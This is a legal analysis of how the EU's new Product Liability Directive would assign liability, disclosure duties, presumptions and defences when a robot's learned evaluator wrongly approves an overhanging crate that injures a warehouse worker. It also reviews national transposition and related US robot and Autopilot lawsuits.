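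The dispute about "self-evolving behaviour" matters less under the Directive than under the Machinery Regulation. An evaluator with fixed weights cannot learn after sale, so the ability to learn is not a factor against it, but its blind spot can still make the robot defective.

The last factor in Article 7(2) concerns a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", and recital 33 gives a smoke alarm as an example. If such a product fails to fulfil its purpose, the court must take that into account. An evaluator that its supplier sells as a safeguard against falling crates resembles the smoke alarm, and it failed to fulfil its purpose when it gave the score of 0.97.

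A supplier that sells its evaluator as a "task success" scorer can argue that the product was never meant to prevent damage. That argument removes the Article 7 factor concerning products meant to prevent damage, but the other factors still apply. The argument is also weaker if the supplier knew that robot makers use such scores to control grippers. Even if an evaluator is meant to prevent damage, a single failure is only one of the circumstances considered in deciding whether it is defective. No court has yet had to decide whether an evaluator that stops 95% of unsafe placements is defective because it misses the other 5%.

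Recital 30 also allows a court to find a product defective without proof of a defect in that unit if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. This suits software well because every robot with the same weights and camera position has the same blind spot. One court judgment about a crate could therefore affect claims about the whole fleet.

### The companies that can stand as defendants

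The robot maker is the most obvious defendant. Article 4(10) treats a company as the manufacturer if it makes the product or puts its own name on it. Under Article 8(1), the manufacturer is also liable for damage caused by a defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to connect. It cannot require the worker to sue the evaluator supplier instead.

The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the robot defective. The policy is a component because it is software that moves the arm, so its supplier is a possible defendant in every version of the crate case.

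If the robot maker is based outside the EU, the worker can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative, a company in the EU that the maker has appointed in writing to act for it. If there is neither, she can sue a fulfilment service provider, which is a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch for goods it does not own. A dealer becomes liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the dealer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

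These substitutes work better for machines than for software. A foreign supplier that delivers its evaluator by download needs no warehouse or packaging, so there may be no fulfilment provider to sue. The robot maker might count as the evaluator's importer, but it is already liable.

A company that substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control can also become its manufacturer under Article 8(2). If a product's safety law sets no threshold for such changes, Article 4(18) provides a fairly broad test, under which a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker had not foreseen and increases the risk. The warehouse that retrained its evaluator to reduce staff calls might well meet that test, but the Machinery Regulation's threshold applies instead, and the retraining may not reach it because of the condition about new protective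 measures.

Article 8(2) applies only if the company also supplies the product or puts it into service after the modification. The Directive defines putting into service as the *first* use of a product that nobody had previously placed on the market. On a literal reading, a warehouse that carries on using its own robot does neither. But Recital 40 treats a substantial modification by software as a new supply or first use at the moment of the change. Either way, the worker may still have a claim against the warehouse under national law.

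### The run-time evaluator

An evaluator on board the robot is a component under Article 4(4), so the worker can sue the evaluator's supplier as well as the robot maker.

The result is the same if the evaluator runs on the supplier's servers. Recital 13 treats software as a product even when customers access it over a network. A digital service can also be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The evaluator meets this condition because the crate robot cannot release a crate until it receives a score. Under Recital 17, a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the internet connection fails, as a robot would if it opened its gripper whenever no score arrived.

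The supplier's best defence is that its evaluator was not defective. The worker has to establish that the evaluator lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this made the robot defective. A general model that correctly scores a crate as being on the right shelf may have worked as its supplier promised, in which case the defect lies in the maker's decision to rely on it with a camera that could not see the back edge. The supplier's advertising and instructions matter because Article 7 includes the product's presentation among the factors for judging defectiveness. If the robot's design is at fault, Article 11 gives the component supplier a separate defence.

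The warehouse might also have bought the evaluator from a company other than the robot maker or its partners. If the warehouse connected it to the gripper without the maker's consent, the maker is not liable for the evaluator's defects. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by providing an interface or by not prohibiting a connection. According to recital 36, the worker can still sue the evaluator's supplier if the evaluator is itself a product, and software that a company sells normally is.

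### Evaluators that never reach the robot

In the training version, the worker can sue the robot maker and the policy supplier without mentioning the reward model. The reward model's flaw then counts only as the cause of a defect in the policy. She would need to sue the evaluator supplier mainly if the other two were insolvent or beyond her reach.

The wording of Article 4(4) makes it hard to call the reward model a component. A component must be something that *is* integrated into or inter-connected with a product, and the reward model's connection had ended by the time the robot existed. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform Key Impacts for Tech Companies* reads "inter-connected" as extending beyond physical incorporation. But its examples, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, operate while the customer is using the product.

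The Directive's treatment of digital manufacturing files supports the same conclusion. These files, such as a design for a 3D printer, direct a machine to make a physical object. Like a reward model, they shape a product without becoming part of it. The legislator expressly named them as products but did not do the same for software that shapes other software.

The worker's lawyer could reply by citing recital 36, under which "any manufacturer involved in the production process" should be liable. Since the definition of a component includes raw materials and intangible items, the lawyer could argue that the scores went into the policy much as steel goes into a robot arm, and that a steel supplier cannot escape liability just because the maker melted the steel down. But a score is information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. Recital 36 also covers a manufacturer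 only if it supplied a defective product or component.

A more promising route is to treat the evaluator as a product in its own right, which it is if its supplier licensed the software to the policy supplier. Article 8(1)(a) makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for the damage that product causes, whether or not it is a component of something else.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) supports a similar claim about harm from social media and chatbots. It concludes that the developers of defective software tools can be liable even when the service that uses those tools falls outside the Directive. It builds partly on *Veedfald*, a 2001 ruling of the Court of Justice about a defective liquid that one hospital produced and another used in treating a patient. The comparison with a reward model is less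 direct, because a reward model contributes to another product rather than to a service.

Suppose a factory oven's faulty thermostat leaves a batch of brake pads brittle, which contributes to a driver's crash. The oven is a product, but under recital 30 a product is defective because it lacks safety, not merely because it does its job badly. The oven's manufacturer would argue that the oven was safe for the people around it. The driver would answer that the purpose of controlling the temperature is to make safe brake pads. The same dispute would arise over a reward model. The worker's case would be stronger if the supplier had advertised its evaluator for training robots that handle heavy loads near people.

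The Directive applies to products that a company supplies for the EU market or first uses in the EU, so it may not cover an evaluator that ran only on servers elsewhere. If the policy supplier licensed the evaluator in California and ran it only there, the evaluator may never have entered the EU market, although the finished policy did.

A reward model that nobody ships is probably not a component of the robot. A claimant could argue that it is a separate defective product, but the argument depends on a broad view of whose safety a development tool must protect, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether that view is correct.

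The release version raises the same difficulty, with a human decision between the scores and the injury. The robot maker looked at ten thousand favourable scores and decided to start deliveries. The European Law Institute identifies causation as a particular obstacle where software only prompted a human decision that then led to harm, and leaves the question largely to national law. This objection is weaker in the training version, where the algorithm converts scores into changes to the policy without a person approving each one, although someone still decided to sell the result.

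Liability under the Directive also depends on whether the evaluator supplier sold a product or a service. If the robot maker licensed the software and ran it on its own videos, it received a product. If it sent the videos away and got back a test report, it probably received a service, and services as such fall outside the Directive. The European Law Institute proposes asking whether the customer or the provider is primarily using the software. IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* goes further and argues that AI results depend so heavily on the people who train, test and evaluate a system that liability for services, which is based on care and competence, is often a better fit. This argument is more persuasive for a hired testing laboratory than for a standard evaluator that a supplier licenses unchanged to many robot makers.

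A company that sold only the labelled training videos is the least likely to be liable, because digital data that is neither software nor a manufacturing file is not a product (Latham & Watkins, *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force*, 2024). If wrong labels caused the blind spot, the evaluator supplier is liable for the evaluator it trained on them.

| Company | Evaluator used at run time | Evaluator used for release tests | Evaluator used in training |
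|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Liable if the robot is defective | Liable if the robot is defective | Liable if the robot is defective |
| Policy supplier | Liable if the policy is defective and made the robot so | Liable if the policy is defective and made the robot so | Liable if the policy is defective and made the robot so |
| Evaluator supplier | Liable if the evaluator is defective and made the robot so | Doubtful, and unlikely if it only supplied a report | Doubtful |
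| Seller of labelled videos | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Deploying company | Only after a substantial modification | Only after a substantial modification | Only after a substantial modification |

### Dividing the bill

Under Article 12, companies that are liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable, so the worker may demand the full amount from any one of them, but she receives it only once. If a court awards her €80,000 in the run-time version, she can collect all of it from the robot maker and leave the companies to settle their shares among themselves.

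Under Article 13, the robot maker still owes the worker the full amount even if the warehouse contributed to the accident by letting people walk behind the shelf.

A company that has paid can seek a contribution from the others, known as recourse. National law determines the shares. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), makes them depend on the circumstances, above all who mainly caused the damage. If a court assigns 50% to the evaluator supplier, 30% to the robot maker and 20% to the policy supplier, a robot maker that has paid the worker can recover €40,000 from the evaluator supplier and €16,000 from the policy supplier. If the evaluator supplier is bankrupt, the other companies bear that loss, and the worker's compensation is not reduced.

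Under Article 12(2), a robot maker has no right of recourse against the maker of a defective software component if it waived that right by contract and the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. Under the EU definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Many makers of specialised evaluators are likely to be that small. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a small subsidiary of a large AI developer would not normally qualify. A start-up that later outgrows the limits keeps the protection for software it sold while it was small.

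The waiver only partly protects the start-up, because it does not bind the worker. If she sues the robot maker, the start-up pays the maker nothing, and the maker bears €64,000 after recovering the policy supplier's share. If she sues the start-up instead, it must pay her €80,000 and can then seek €40,000 from the other two companies, leaving it to bear its own €40,000 share. A careful start-up would therefore also ask the robot maker for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for such claims.

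In the training version, the policy supplier can seek recourse from the evaluator supplier under Article 14 only if the evaluator supplier is itself liable under Article 8, which is doubtful. Otherwise, the policy supplier would have to rely on its licence contract, and many software licences cap the licensor's liability at a modest sum. The validity of such a cap between the two companies depends on national contract law.

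Article 15 prohibits contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding liability towards the injured person, here the worker, and recital 56 gives financial ceilings as an example. A clause that reads "not for use in safety applications" therefore cannot remove liability for a defective evaluator. It may still help the supplier show what the evaluator was for, which bears on whether it was defective.

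### Free and open-source evaluators

Many robotics evaluators come from research groups that publish them for free. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a robot maker downloads such an evaluator from a university and installs it, the robot maker is liable for its defects under recital 15, and the university owes the worker nothing under the Directive. The German bill contains an express rule to the same effect.

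The exclusion depends on the licence as well as the price. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. If a developer publishes an evaluator's weights but forbids commercial use, the evaluator would not fit that description, although the developer might still escape liability if it never supplied the evaluator commercially.

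It is less clear whether companies that give models away are liable. Software counts as commercial if users pay for it with money or, in most cases, with their personal data. Neither applies to a free evaluator that a company publishes in the hope of selling cloud computing or robot arms. Januschewsky suspects, but is not sure, that the business setting matters more than whether the product is free. The definition of supplying a product supports this view, because it includes supply free of charge in the course of a commercial activity.

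A robot maker that uses a free evaluator bears the whole liability for that component, so the €40,000 in the example stays with the maker and the policy supplier.

### The state of national laws

The worker will sue under a national statute, but many Member States will miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for bringing theirs into force. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve states had draft legislation and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

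Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the law that day and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria has moved more slowly. The consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

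The national statutes should be similar, since Article 3 forbids stricter or more lenient rules unless the Directive allows them. But some differences are emerging. Denmark, for instance, plans to keep a rule that requires dealers to prove they did not make the product dangerous, and Reed Smith expects disputes over whether the Directive permits this.

If the crate falls in a country that has not yet implemented the Directive, the court must interpret the existing law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. The worker may also have a claim against the state for any compensation she lost through the delay. Her claim against the robot maker should survive in most cases, because the old laws already cover physical products such as robots. The suppliers of the policy and the evaluator gain more from the delay, since under the old rules they can still argue that software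 is not a product.

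## Proving the defect and defending against the claim

Whichever national statute applies, the injured worker has to prove her case, but the companies hold most of the evidence. She knows that a crate fell on her, but she probably does not know that the robot maker used a learned evaluator, or that it approved the crate's position.

### Getting the evidence

Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The Directive does not define plausibility, but the threshold must be lower than proof, because disclosure exists to help claimants prove their claims. A medical report, a photograph of the fallen crate and a colleague's statement that only the robot loads that shelf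 should be enough, without a theory about the robot's neural networks.

Her request has to be necessary and proportionate. A demand for "all data about the robot" would probably fail, because under recital 42 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), courts should avoid non-specific searches for irrelevant information. In the run-time version of the case, she could reasonably ask for the images of this crate, its score, the pass mark, the model version and the maker's tests with badly placed crates. In the release version, she would want the trial videos and the rule the maker used to decide to start deliveries. In the training version, the useful records are the policy supplier's reward scores and the evaluator supplier's instructions to its labellers.

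A court can order a defendant to present evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost is proportionate. Recital 42 also covers documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. The maker might have to turn millions of log entries into a list of every crate that the evaluator approved and staff later moved. Member States differ on this. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order such new documents. Finland's draft lets them decide only how a party presents existing evidence, and it rules out enforcement by fines or bailiffs.

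In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chamber of commerce and industry DIHK complained that the disclosure rules would require companies to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. In its response to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, the government stated that the rules concern only evidence manufacturers already have and create no new duty to document anything. The Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297* contains both sides of that exchange. The government is right as a matter of law, but a manufacturer with thin records will struggle to rebut a presumption, so there is still practical pressure to document. The Bundesrat also doubted the government's estimate that a disclosure request would take a court 30 minutes on average, which seems optimistic for a dispute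 about model weights.

The right to disclosure has two important gaps, which Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, described in an expert opinion for the Bundestag in April 2026. It applies only within a lawsuit, and it does not cover third parties, including the authorities that receive safety reports. If the worker sues only the robot maker, she may be unable to get the evaluator supplier's records, unless the court accepts that a contractual right to obtain them puts them at the maker's disposal. She can solve this by also suing the supplier, but she risks paying its legal costs if she loses. Wagner sees little need for a right to disclosure before a lawsuit, because a company with good evidence has a strong incentive to show it early and deter a hopeless claim.

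Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court can limit who sees them. It can restrict access to documents and hearings or release redacted versions under recital 45. Wagner wants Germany to go further and introduce a true in camera procedure, in which only the judges and neutral experts see the secret material. This would suit an evaluator's weights, since neither the worker nor her lawyer could learn anything from reading them. An expert could run the model on pictures of overhanging crates and report the scores. The worker should still be able to propose some of the pictures, because an expert who tests only front views will find nothing wrong.

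Internal correspondence may reveal more than the model's weights. Reed Smith points out that many Member States do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, so an email from the maker's in-house lawyer asking about the view behind the shelf could end up in court.

She should not wait too long to sue. Article 16 gives her three years from the day she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If the crate falls on 1 October 2027, she can still sue in September 2030, but the maker may lawfully have deleted the record of the 0.97 score in October 2028.

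### What a court must presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lightens it through presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut. The table shows how they apply to a claim against the robot maker.

| Ground | What the worker must show | What the court presumes | How the maker could rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | The robot was defective | Prove by other evidence that the robot was safe |
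| Breach of safety law | The robot broke a mandatory requirement meant to protect against this kind of injury | The robot was defective | Prove that the robot was safe despite the breach |
| Obvious malfunction | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury | The robot was defective | Prove that the robot worked safely and something else went wrong |
| Typical damage | The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause such injuries | The defect caused the injury | Prove another cause, such as a forklift that hit the shelf |
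| Excessive difficulty | Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Contest the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

The presumption for withheld evidence applies only to evidence the maker still has, so it does not cover a log the maker lawfully deleted.

Recital 46 gives a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. A robot that threw a crate across the aisle would be as clear a case. The overhanging crate is more debatable, because the arm, the gripper and the software all ran without a fault message. But a photograph of the crate sticking out 15 centimetres over a walkway would give the worker a good argument, since that is clearly not a proper way to store machine parts. The evaluator's score of 0.97 would not help her, because a correctly stored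 crate could get the same score.

The presumption for excessive difficulty fits learned models most directly. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the technologies that can make a case complex, as well as causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The worker must argue, but need not prove, that proof is excessively difficult. She must then show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The Directive attaches no percentage to "likely", but the standard is lower than the high degree of probability that many national courts demand.

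She may not need this presumption against the robot maker, and may not get it, because it is easy to explain to a judge that the camera faces the front of the shelf and the crate hangs over the back. The presumption is more useful against the suppliers in the training version, where thousands of scores shaped the policy. Even there, it only establishes facts, so it cannot settle whether a reward model is legally a component or a product.

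Article 10 contains presumptions about a product's defectiveness and about the link between that defectiveness and the damage. The case against a component supplier also involves the link between the defective component and the defective product, which Article 10 does not expressly mention. A court might extend the presumptions to this link or leave the worker to prove it under national rules.

The threshold may differ between countries. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulties might be enough there. Reed Smith notes that the Directive does not expressly allow Member States to vary this threshold. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

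### Which breaches of safety law count

The worker's best way to prove a defect is to show a breach of safety law, but the Directive is inconsistent about the effect of such a breach. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Under Article 10, the same breach only creates a presumption of defectiveness, which the maker may rebut. Wagner argues that the Court of Justice will have to resolve this contradiction. If Article 7 prevails, proving the breach proves the defect, whereas under Article 10 the maker may still try to show that the robot was safe enough.

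The robot was sold in March 2027, so the Machinery Regulation applies, and its requirements on falling objects and control logic both protect against the kind of injury the claimant suffered. If the maker had sold the robot over Christmas 2026, she would have to cite the 2006 machinery directive, which also requires precautions against falling objects but has no special rules for self-evolving systems. The duties modelled on the AI Act will help only people injured by robots sold after the delegated act starts to apply.

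A software update does not normally help a worker injured by an older robot. According to the explanatory notes to the German bill, updates to a product sold before 9 December 2026 bring it under the new law only if they amount to a substantial modification. Without such a modification, the worker would have neither the Directive's disclosure right nor its presumptions.

It is less clear whether a purely procedural breach is enough. Suppose the broad reading of "self-evolving behaviour" is correct and the maker never had a notified body assess its run-time evaluator. The maker would argue that the test under Article 10 is whether the product breaks a safety requirement, and that a certificate would not have moved the camera or changed any weights. The worker would reply that the law requires outside assessment because manufacturers may misjudge these systems, so the duty exists to protect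 people like her.

Recital 46 gives some support to both. It treats a product as non-compliant if it lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires, even though logging would not stop a crate from falling. This suggests that a requirement can count even if it does not directly prevent the injury. But logging is a feature of the robot, and an assessment is something the maker does, so the missing assessment alone probably does not trigger the presumption. The worker can still use it to ask what a competent assessor would have found. If the assessor would have found that the camera could not see the back edge, she has a substantive breach as well.

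The same distinction applies to missing records. If the robot could not record decisions that the Machinery Regulation required it to record, recital 46 supports a presumption of defectiveness. If the robot recorded the decision and the maker refuses to hand over the record, the presumption for withheld evidence applies. Neither presumption fits squarely if the maker unlawfully lost the record, because the robot had the required function and the maker no longer has the evidence. The Directive leaves sanctions for such conduct to national law. A gap in the technical file, such as a missing description of the training data, is an even weaker ground for presuming a defect, though it may make the maker's other evidence less convincing.

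### Defences after a defect is proven

A company can still escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. One defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the maker first supplied the robot. This defence fails in the crate case because the camera never had a view of the back edge.

The defence could matter if the original evaluator rejected overhanging crates and a later version approved them, but Article 11(2) removes it where the defect comes from software, an update or a connected digital service within the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer uploaded the faulty version in June 2027, it is liable as if it had sold the robot with that version installed. The same applies if the evaluator supplier changed the model on its own servers and the manufacturer had authorised that service, because recital 50 treats authorised third-party software as within the manufacturer's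 control.

The maker also loses the defence if the robot lacked an update necessary to maintain safety. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a maker that stops supplying them bears the resulting liability. If the maker supplied the update and the warehouse failed to install it, recital 51 protects the maker.

The case is harder when a warehouse bypasses a lock and retrains the evaluator, because the maker may still be able to send updates to the robot. The Bundesrat objected that the German bill could make a maker liable for any later software fault as long as the maker kept some control over the product. It read the Directive as requiring the cause of the defect to be within the maker's control. That reading fits the text of Article 11(2) better and would leave the maker a defence against the warehouse's retraining.

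Another, narrower defence applies only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. No law required the robot maker to film the shelf only from the front, so this defence would not apply. Approval by a notified body would not be enough either, because it would allow the maker to sell the design without requiring the maker to build it.

The evaluator supplier has its own defence if the robot's defect is attributable to the robot's design or to instructions the robot maker gave the supplier. Suppose the supplier's manual requires a view of every edge, but the maker installed only a front camera. An expert could add a rear camera and rerun the evaluator on the same overhanging crate. If the score drops to 0.1, the fault lies mainly in the maker's design. If it stays near 0.97 with the overhang visible, the supplier loses its best argument. The defence is also weak if the supplier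 sold the evaluator for use with a single camera and included no way to report a blocked view.

Under Article 13, fault on the worker's side can reduce or exclude her compensation. She might lose part of it if she climbed over a barrier into a closed aisle, but would be unlikely to lose any for walking along an open one.

### The state-of-the-art defence

Article 11 also exempts a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. It looks like the most promising defence for learned models, because developers often cannot explain why a model made a particular mistake.

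The leading case is C-300/95, the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law let a producer escape liability if a producer of similar goods could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The Court dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the provision in a way that conflicted with the old directive. But it held producers to the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, rather than to the practice of their own industry, and presumed that they had this knowledge. The knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

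The new Directive adopts this test in recital 52 and extends the period. If the maker keeps control of the robot after sale, for example because it can send updates, knowledge that becomes accessible during that time also counts. The recital makes it difficult for a maker to argue that it can choose the earlier date. A maker might still try, because Article 11 is worded more loosely, with "or" between the time of sale and the period of control.

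The published experiments make the defence difficult to use in the crate case. Liang and colleagues showed that evaluators return scores even when the decisive view is missing, and Luo and colleagues showed that training on flawed scores can make a wrong behaviour more common. These studies appeared in 2026, and the Directive covers only products supplied from 9 December 2026, so no maker under the new rules can say it sold its robot before this research existed. The maker also cannot argue that warehouse engineers do not read robotics papers, because the Court expressly refused to limit the relevant knowledge to one industry. Even without the research, the maker could have discovered this defect by walking round the shelf to look.

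The defence is more plausible for a rare error. An evaluator might work well from every angle but approve overhanging crates when a particular pattern of reflective tape appears in the picture. The maker could argue that nobody can test every possible image. The worker would answer that researchers knew such errors occur, even if nobody had found this one.

German case law supports her by analogy. Wagner explains that the Federal Court of Justice allows the defence for faults of design and instruction but denies it for manufacturing faults, which affect single units, even though no quality control can find them all. The analogy may not persuade a court, because a flaw in the weights is present in every robot with the same model and so resembles a design fault. The maker would still have to prove that available methods could not have revealed the error, and the defence would fail if an expert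 found it in a week with a standard search tool.

Experience suggests that manufacturers should not count on the defence. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used it successfully under the German product liability statute. The German insurers' association GDV nevertheless considers it more important than before, because it offsets wider liability and is needed to keep the risks insurable. The defence could succeed for the first time in a software case, but it is unlikely to do so for an evaluator that cannot detect the relevant edge.

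Not every country allows the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith. Hungary restricts it for medicines and Germany for genetically engineered products, but neither restriction affects robots. Covington also lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden among the countries that retain the defence, in some cases with exceptions for particular sectors. Under Article 18, a country that wants to keep an existing exclusion must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country may introduce a new exclusion only for specific categories of product, and must justify it in the public interest. A state could in principle exclude the defence for robots with learned safety functions, but none appears to have proposed this.

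### Would the robot have placed the crate there anyway?

The worker only has to link the robot's defect to her injury in her claim against the robot maker. The robot left the crate overhanging, the crate fell, and a broken shoulder is the kind of injury a falling crate causes. Her claim does not depend on whether the policy or the evaluator contributed more to the accident. That matters when she sues the evaluator's supplier and when the companies divide the compensation between them.

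In the run-time version, the supplier might argue that the policy had already pushed the crate too far and would have released it even without an evaluator. The policy had pushed the crate too far, but a correct low score would have kept the gripper closed and brought a person to the shelf. The policy caused the bad position and the evaluator's approval caused the release, so both contributed.

To prove this, an expert needs the camera images, the instruction, the score, the pass mark, the model version and the time of the gripper command. Running the stored version on the stored images should reproduce a score close to 0.97. Small numerical differences between processors can change the last digits, which would matter for a score of 0.901 but not for 0.97. The log must also show that the gripper waited for the score, because a software fault might have opened it regardless.

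The person called to the shelf might still have released the crate without looking behind it. The robot's records of earlier stops can help show how likely that was. If staff released the crate without moving it in 30 of the last 200 stops, a correct score would probably have prevented the accident. If they did so in 180, the supplier has a serious argument that it would not have, although the maker would then have to explain why it relied on a safeguard that staff routinely overrode.

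In the release version, the question is whether the maker would have sold the robot if the evaluator had scored the trials correctly. The most useful document is a release rule the maker wrote before the trials. Suppose it required 99% of 10,000 placements to be good. If 300 crates were overhanging, the true success rate was at most 97%, and a correct evaluation would have stopped deliveries. If only 50 were overhanging and the other placements were good, the rate was 99.5%, and the robot would have passed despite the evaluator's error. The blame would then fall on a rule that tolerated 50 dangerous placements.

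The old videos show only the front of the shelf, so rescoring them will not supply these numbers. An expert would have to run the same version of the policy on the same kind of shelf and measure the overhang from behind.

The training version is the most difficult, because no single score caused the push. The best evidence would come from training the policy twice from the same starting point, once with the flawed evaluator and once with a corrected one, and comparing how often each result leaves crates overhanging:

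share due to the flaw = (rate with flawed evaluator − rate with corrected evaluator) ÷ rate with flawed evaluator

Luo and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their drawer experiment. On the physical robot the two rates were 24.2% and 10.0%, so the flaw would account for about 59% of the wrong-drawer failures. But the difference is uncertain, and the true share could be below 20% or close to 100%.

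For the crate robot, the invented figures used earlier gave 23% overhanging placements after training with the flawed evaluator. If a corrected evaluator had scored overhanging placements 0.1 instead of 0.9, the same formula would have predicted about 6%, so roughly three quarters of the overhanging crates would be due to the flaw. Comparing the flawed evaluator with a working one is fairer because the worker's complaint is that the evaluator was defective. The evaluator supplier might prefer a comparison with the untrained policy, which left 10% overhanging, because this reduces the share due to the flaw to just over half.

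A share of three quarters should be enough to make the causal link "likely", which is all she needs to show if the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult. It does not prove that the flaw caused this particular push, and it may fall short of the high probability that some national courts otherwise require.

She may have trouble getting the experiment done, because Recital 42 covers documents that a defendant compiles from existing evidence, and a new training run goes beyond that. She could ask for the starting policy, the training settings and the evaluator's weights, and have an expert repeat the training in simulation if national procedure allows it. A simpler check is to measure the overhang in stored attempts and compare their scores. If overhanging crates scored as high as square ones, the reward did not discourage overhang.

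## Accidents, court cases and claims against the company using the robot

As of early December 2026, no published court decision or official accident report appears to have dealt with a learned evaluator that wrongly approved a robot's harmful action. The law on the crate accident therefore has to be worked out from statutes and from cases about other machines.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that such accidents do not happen, because accident reports seldom explain what the software did. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a 2019 report from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. An employee who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed the interlocked door, and a robotic arm then struck the employee and ruptured their intestines. The summary does not explain why the arm moved. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed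 When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 death in more detail. A 63-year-old employee had adjusted a sensor, watched the robots complete two cycles and stepped into one robot's area during the third. Neither entry mentions a learned model, and these were probably conventional robots. But if an evaluator had approved either movement, reports like these might not have mentioned it.

European accident statistics classify the physical event and the object involved, so they would not reveal an evaluator's mistake either. Court decisions will become easier to find because Article 19 of the Product Liability Directive requires Member States to publish final judgments from appeal courts and supreme courts, and the Commission to collect them in a public database. The database will not include settlements or first-instance judgments that nobody appeals. A robot maker has a good reason to settle,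 because a judgment about one robot could help everyone injured by the same model.

### Robot injuries and driving software in US courts

The closest real case to the crate accident is a suit against Starship Technologies, whose small wheeled robots deliver food. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in autumn 2023. According to her complaint, a robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down. She alleges a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment. The university police report describes the robot driving away and then reversing again, and the officer noted a cut on her arm.

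The lawsuit described in *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) is before the Maricopa County Superior Court, and no judgment has been reported. Starship gave police the robot's video, but the published accounts do not explain why the robot reversed or mention a learned evaluator. A New Jersey cyclist also says he plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a collision with a robot (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company for Repeatedly Striking and Injuring*).

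The litigation against Tesla has gone much further. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025).

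The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla, which made its share about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard safety features. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla in July.

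The jury reached its verdict under Florida law, in a case about a driving system and how people use it, not about a second model that approves the first one's decisions. Still, the verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when a person was obviously careless.

On the same facts, Tesla would owe a different amount under the Product Liability Directive. The Directive provides compensation but no punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for pain and suffering. But Tesla could not use the driver's fault to reduce its liability to the victims to one third, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction on the ground that a third party contributed to the damage.

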